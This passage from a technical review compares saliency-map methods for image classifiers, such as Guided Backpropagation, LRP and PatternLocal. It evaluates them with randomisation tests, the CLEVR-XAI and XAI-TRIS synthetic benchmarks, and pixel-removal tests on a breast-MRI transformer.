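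Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treat the test as a complementary diagnostic. That criticism explains why a faithful map may change only to a limited extent, but it does not account for the SplitLRP maps, in which the order of pixels hardly changed at all. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the very large gradients that build up in a network without negative weights. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues on chains of non-negative matrices suggests a simpler explanation, which is that signals from different starting points align when there are no negative weights.

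The same paper confirms that randomisation and pixel removal can give very different results. Zimmermann and Loho replaced the highest-rated 20 per cent of pixels with the average colour and measured how far the class score fell, so a higher number is better. On VGG-16, the figures were 2.30 for Guided Backpropagation, 1.85 for Integrated Gradients, 1.72 for DeConvNet and 1.59 for a random map. The Guided Backpropagation map came from an early layer selected using separate photographs. On ResNet-18, Guided Backpropagation had the highest figure of any method, 1.76. Two signal methods that both do badly under randomisation can therefore differ a great deal in how well they find pixels that affect the class score.

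*Playing the Network Backward* found a similar contrast on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper's own reference method, a version of LRP, kept more of its pixel ranking under randomisation than any other method, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The gradient kept less of its ranking, but when the highest-rated pixels were removed first, it did worse than the reference method and worst of the main methods.

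Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the known problems with attribution methods, along with sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods. They trace such problems to each method's mathematical assumptions and want researchers to report those assumptions with the attribution map.

### How much weight a result can bear

A pass means that the weights, or noise that varies with them, affect the map. One can check for noise by comparing the trained network's maps for two nearly identical copies of a photograph. If these maps differ as much as the trained and random networks' maps do, the pass is weak evidence that the map reflects what the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld consider the test too weak to choose between the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, because both methods pass it on their tasks.

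The meaning of a failed randomisation test depends on how much of the network is random. If only the upper layers are random, some similarity between the maps from the trained and randomised networks may be correct, particularly when the maps are compared in absolute values or the network has skip connections. If the whole network is random and the map does not change, someone who sees only the map cannot tell whether the network has been trained. This conclusion is limited to the networks and images tested, and it does not mean that the map marks the wrong region.

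Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests completely in 2018, and the objections about signs, noise and trained lower layers do not explain that failure. The objection about the task might explain part of it, because the maps from the trained and randomised networks may both mark the right place in an image of a digit or a bone.

The objections refute the broader claim that Guided Backpropagation never reflects training, and they show that lower similarity scores alone are not a reason to prefer the gradient. They do not weaken the evidence that Guided Backpropagation recovers the image from random filters and gives nearly the same map for different classes, because neither finding relies on a randomisation score.

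## Tests in which the relevant pixels are known

Randomisation tests can show that a saliency map does not depend on the network, but not that a map marks the right pixels. Researchers cannot check this directly on ordinary photographs because they do not know which pixels the network used. Synthetic images partly solve this problem, because their designer decides which pixels determine the label and can score a map by how much of it falls on them.

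Such a score is valid only if the trained model relies on the pixels the designer had in mind. High accuracy on new images makes this likely but doesn't prove it. A network might use only part of a shape, which is just as correct as using all of it, or a shadow that the designer left out of the mask. It might also use suppressors, which help only by cancelling a distractor.

### Questions about rendered scenes

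CLEVR is a collection of computer-rendered scenes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Arras and colleagues used its generator to build CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark for saliency maps. They rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. Each question comes with a small program that picks out objects step by step, so it also yields a mask of the relevant objects' pixels. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve comparing, counting or locating several objects.

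A map receives two scores, both between 0 and 1:

- Mass accuracy is the sum of the map's values inside the mask divided by their sum over the whole image.
- Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-rated pixels as the mask contains, and gives the share of them that lie inside it.

Suppose an image has four pixels, the mask covers the first two, and the map is (6, 1, 2, 1). The mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest values are at the first and third pixels, so the rank accuracy is 1/2. A map doesn't have to fill the mask evenly to score well on either measure, but its rank accuracy is lower if it marks only part of the mask.

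The network has four convolutional layers for the scene and a separate part that processes the question. Seven fully connected layers then combine their outputs. The network answers 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average scores for those correct answers and for the subset of them in which the object covers more than 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels.

| Method | Mass, all | Rank, all | Mass, large objects | Rank, large objects |
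|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The average target covers 428 pixels, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. A map that marked all the objects equally and nothing else would reach roughly 0.17. An edge detector could not do much better, because it does not take the question as input. Guided Backpropagation scores 0.58, which is good evidence that its maps are more than edge maps. The score must also come from training, since a network with random weights cannot connect the word "cyan" with cyan pixels. This agrees with what Yona and Greenfeld found on images with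 several objects.

Guided Backpropagation puts 28 per cent of its mass on the background, compared with 4 per cent for LRP and 3 per cent for Integrated Gradients. Some of this mass may fall on shadows, which a network could use to recognise a shape but which the masks leave out. Guided Backpropagation's lead over the gradient also depends on the size of the object, since the gradient does better by mass on large objects.

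Arras and colleagues chose the best version of each method on the same questions and masks they then used to score it. For mass accuracy, the best way to merge the colour channels nearly always involved squaring the values, which favours maps with a few strong peaks. In the four-pixel example, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 0.70 to 0.88 and leaves the rank accuracy unchanged.

The tuning mattered most for the two leading methods. Integrated Gradients dropped to 0.27 with a baseline of zero, and LRP did very poorly when it used its basic rule in every layer. LRP's first place therefore depended on well-chosen rules, and a user without masks might choose worse ones. There were only two variants of Guided Backpropagation to choose from.

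### Two variants of the ReLU rule

Applying the modified rule at every ReLU, rather than only in the convolutional layers, raised Guided Backpropagation's mass accuracy by about 0.10. With the rule only in the convolutional layers, its mass accuracy was about the same as the gradient's.

DeConvNet's accuracy was about 0.15 higher with the modified rule only in the convolutional layers. With the rule in every layer, its accuracy was close to zero. Arras and colleagues do not explain this, but it follows from the network's design. The network has no max-pooling and hence no switches, so DeConvNet's backward pass uses nothing from the scene or the question. The fully connected layers also treat all positions alike. Apart from its scale, the map is therefore the same for every scene with the same predicted answer, so it cannot show where the object is.

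The restricted variant recovers some information about position because the ordinary gradient passes through the gates of the fully connected layers. These gates distinguish only the 7×7 positions of the last convolutional grid, each of which corresponds to over 300 pixels. Grad-CAM uses the same grid, which probably explains much of its low score too. The benchmark confirms the finding by Springenberg and colleagues that DeConvNet fails without switches, but it provides little evidence about how DeConvNet performs on a network with max-pooling.

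### Did the network look at the right object?

Arras and colleagues checked the main assumption by repeating the test with only questions about colour. An object's colour is visible only on the object, so a correct answer must depend on those pixels. The scores changed little. Guided Backpropagation's mass score rose from 0.58 to 0.64, and the gradient's stayed at 0.49.

In one case, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and wrongly answered "brown", and the maps marked a brown cylinder instead of the ball. All methods scored zero on this question, although the maps probably showed the real reason for the answer. The benchmark therefore leaves out wrong answers.

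The results for complex questions were similar. With the strictest mask, which contains only the objects that the question identifies uniquely, the mass accuracy was 0.82 for LRP, 0.65 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.45 for the gradient and 0.17 for DeConvNet.

Arras and colleagues think these results contradict the earlier findings against Guided Backpropagation and LRP. They suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction, and that the loss of class information that Sixt and colleagues found may matter only in networks much deeper than their own, which has 12 layers.

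The findings conflict less than they seem to. The tests of class sensitivity kept the forward pass fixed and started the backward pass from another class. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question changes the forward pass and therefore the gates. This can change Guided Backpropagation's map, even if the map would be nearly the same for "metal" and "rubber" as answers to a single question. The benchmark always starts the backward pass from the predicted answer, so it cannot detect this insensitivity to the answer.

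### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

The plain background of CLEVR-XAI offers few suppressors. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made them the main difficulty. Their images are 64×64 grey pictures of shapes made of four square blocks, a T or an L, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

| Task | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Linear | whether there is a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
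| Multiplicative | the same, but the shape rescales the background instead of being added to it |
| Rigid | whether the shape is a T or an L, at any position and turned by any multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | whether the T and the L, both always present, are both bright or both dark, or one of each |

The background is white noise, the same noise after strong blurring, or an ImageNet photograph. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside the shape carries information about the noise under the shape and acts as a suppressor. Models use this information to classify more accurately. On the linear task, a linear model was right 89.7 per cent of the time with white noise and 100 per cent of the time with blurred noise, even though the shape was fainter in the blurred version.

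Clark and colleagues adopt the standard of Wilming and colleagues, so marking a suppressor counts as an error. They also count pixels as important if the data were constructed to tie them to the label, because no single pixel is informative on its own in XOR.

Two of the three scores are essentially the mass and rank accuracy of CLEVR-XAI. The third is based on the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance a map's importance would have to move to match the mask. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the longest distance in the image, about 89 pixels. A map whose importance has to move 9 pixels on average still scores 0.9, so small differences in score can matter.

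The study tested sixteen saliency methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. It also included four baselines that ignore the model: the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself with negative values set to zero.

No method was best on every test, and most did worse on blurred backgrounds than on white noise, as would be expected if the methods mark suppressors. On the rigid task with a blurred background, the Laplace filter beat every method on the fully connected network, including DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. It came close to doing so on the convolutional network, and it beat nearly all the methods on XOR with a blurred background. Clark and colleagues present the scores as box plots and do not discuss DeConvNet or Guided Backpropagation separately.

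PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, for which the theory of patterns is exact. By mass accuracy, PatternAttribution had the best result on white noise with both the linear model and the fully connected network. It also had the best result on XOR with white noise in the fully connected network. Both methods did worse on the rigid task than on the tasks with fixed shapes.

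A likely reason is that each neuron has one fixed pattern for every image that activates it. In a fully connected network, a first-layer pattern covers the whole image and averages over all the positions the shape can take. Clark and colleagues observe that the two methods tend to reproduce the shapes of both classes. On XOR this is correct, because both shapes are in every image. On the linear task each image contains only one shape, but the mask includes both positions because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. A map that shows the absent shape therefore gets a perfect score, although a method meant to show the pattern in this image should not include it.

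The Laplace filter's success depends on how the images were made. The filter responds to sharp changes in brightness, and the shapes have much sharper edges than the background because the designers blurred them with a width of 1.5 pixels and the background with a width of 10. For features of equal height, the filter's response is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the blur width, so it is about 44 times stronger at the shapes' edges than in the background. If the image also contained an irrelevant shape, the filter would mark that too. The result is damaging for methods that had access to the model and still did worse than the filter, but it doesn't make edge detection a good explanation.

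### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to keep the advantage of patterns on non-linear tasks. PatternLocal does not learn a pattern for every neuron. It computes a single pattern for the whole model in the neighbourhood of one image:

1. Choose the image to explain and a way to describe it, h(x). The description can be the pixels themselves, patches of similar pixels (superpixels) or a compressed version of the image.
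2. Hide random parts of the image, record the network's output each time, and fit a linear model to the results. Its weights are w. This is the existing method LIME, which would show w as its map.
3. Describe the training images in the same way, and give each a weight that falls with its distance from the chosen image.
4. Compute the linear model's output for each training image, ỹ = wᵀh(x).
5. Compute the pattern a = cov[h(x), ỹ] / (var(ỹ) + λ), using the weights from step 3 for the covariance and variance.

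The constant λ is meant to stabilise the estimate. In this formula it only increases the number that divides every entry, so it has no effect once the map is scaled for display. A second version of the method penalises absolute values instead, which sets small entries to zero. The formula also assumes that the weighted average of the data in the neighbourhood is zero. If the data are not centred in this way, part of the average image ends up in the pattern, much as in PatternNet's two-component formula.

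The weights in step 3 involve a compromise, which the earlier two-pixel example can illustrate. Pixel 1 is signal plus distractor, pixel 2 is only distractor, and the linear model has the weights (1, −1). Suppose the image to explain is (2, 1):

| Training image | Output ỹ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the pattern would be (1, 0), the true signal direction. With the weights in the table, it is (0.8, −0.2), so the suppressor gets some importance, though far less than in w. This happens because favouring similar images makes the signal and distractor correlated within the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues prove that a suppressor gets exactly zero importance in their three-input example, but the proof assumes that the weighting doesn't change the data's covariances.

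PatternLocal was tested on three of the XAI-TRIS tasks, with backgrounds of white and blurred noise. On a fully connected network, it clearly did better than the other saliency methods, including LIME and Guided Backpropagation, on the XOR and rigid tasks. On the rigid task with a blurred background, however, it either matched the Sobel and Laplace filters or did worse. The comparison did not include PatternNet or PatternAttribution, so it does not show how much the local approach improves on them.

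The settings for PatternLocal came from a search over 200 combinations, each scored against the true masks of separate validation images. Guided Backpropagation has no such settings. Real images have no true masks, so PatternLocal's neighbourhood cannot be chosen this way for them.

In a second test, the network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones in brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each. Over the whole test set, PatternLocal and LIME did worse than the other saliency methods, and PatternLocal placed 97 per cent of its importance outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that the many superpixels with low importance cause most of this error. In the examples they show, PatternLocal's top-rated superpixels fit the lesions better than LIME's. Even so, their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too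 strong.

PatternLocal also needs enough training images that resemble the one being studied, with corresponding parts in the same places. Brain scans in a standard position come close to meeting this requirement, but holiday photographs do not.

### Removing pixels from real images

Real images have no mask of the pixels a network used, so researchers usually resort to removal tests like the one PatternAttribution did well on in 2017. But removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the replacement also affects the network's output.

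Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the score depends on what replaces a removed patch. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches from the highest-rated to the lowest and calculated the area under the confidence curve, so a lower area is better. They compared four replacements: a very dark value, a very bright value, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which keeps the transformer from using the patch.

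| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Very bright | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over positions. With very dark patches, every method was within about 0.01 of a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176. The very dark and very bright values lie outside the range of the test scans, so the network probably reacted more to the strange patches than to the loss of information.

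Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement goes further than their results support. The same two methods lead in every row, and their order changes only by differences well within the margin of error. The change in how far the methods beat a random order matters more. The study used only 116 test scans and a classifier that was right only 57 per cent of the time, and it tested no signal methods.

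Researchers have mostly tested signal methods on convolutional networks, which don't allow attention masking. Removing pixels from these networks' inputs always means replacing them with some colour or blur, so a ranking based on a single kind of replacement is weak evidence, especially when the differences are small.

Even with a perfect way to remove pixels, a removal test would not establish whether a map shows the signal, because it can give a high score to a map that marks a suppressor, which XAI-TRIS counts as an error. A map's overlap with a lesion on a scan does not establish this either, because the two may overlap even if the network relied on something else.

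Class sensitivity also complicates comparisons on real images. Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class did not cancel. With attention masking, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. If Guided Backpropagation does worse than Grad-CAM on such a test, the reason may be that its maps barely change with the class, not that it fails to find what the network detected.
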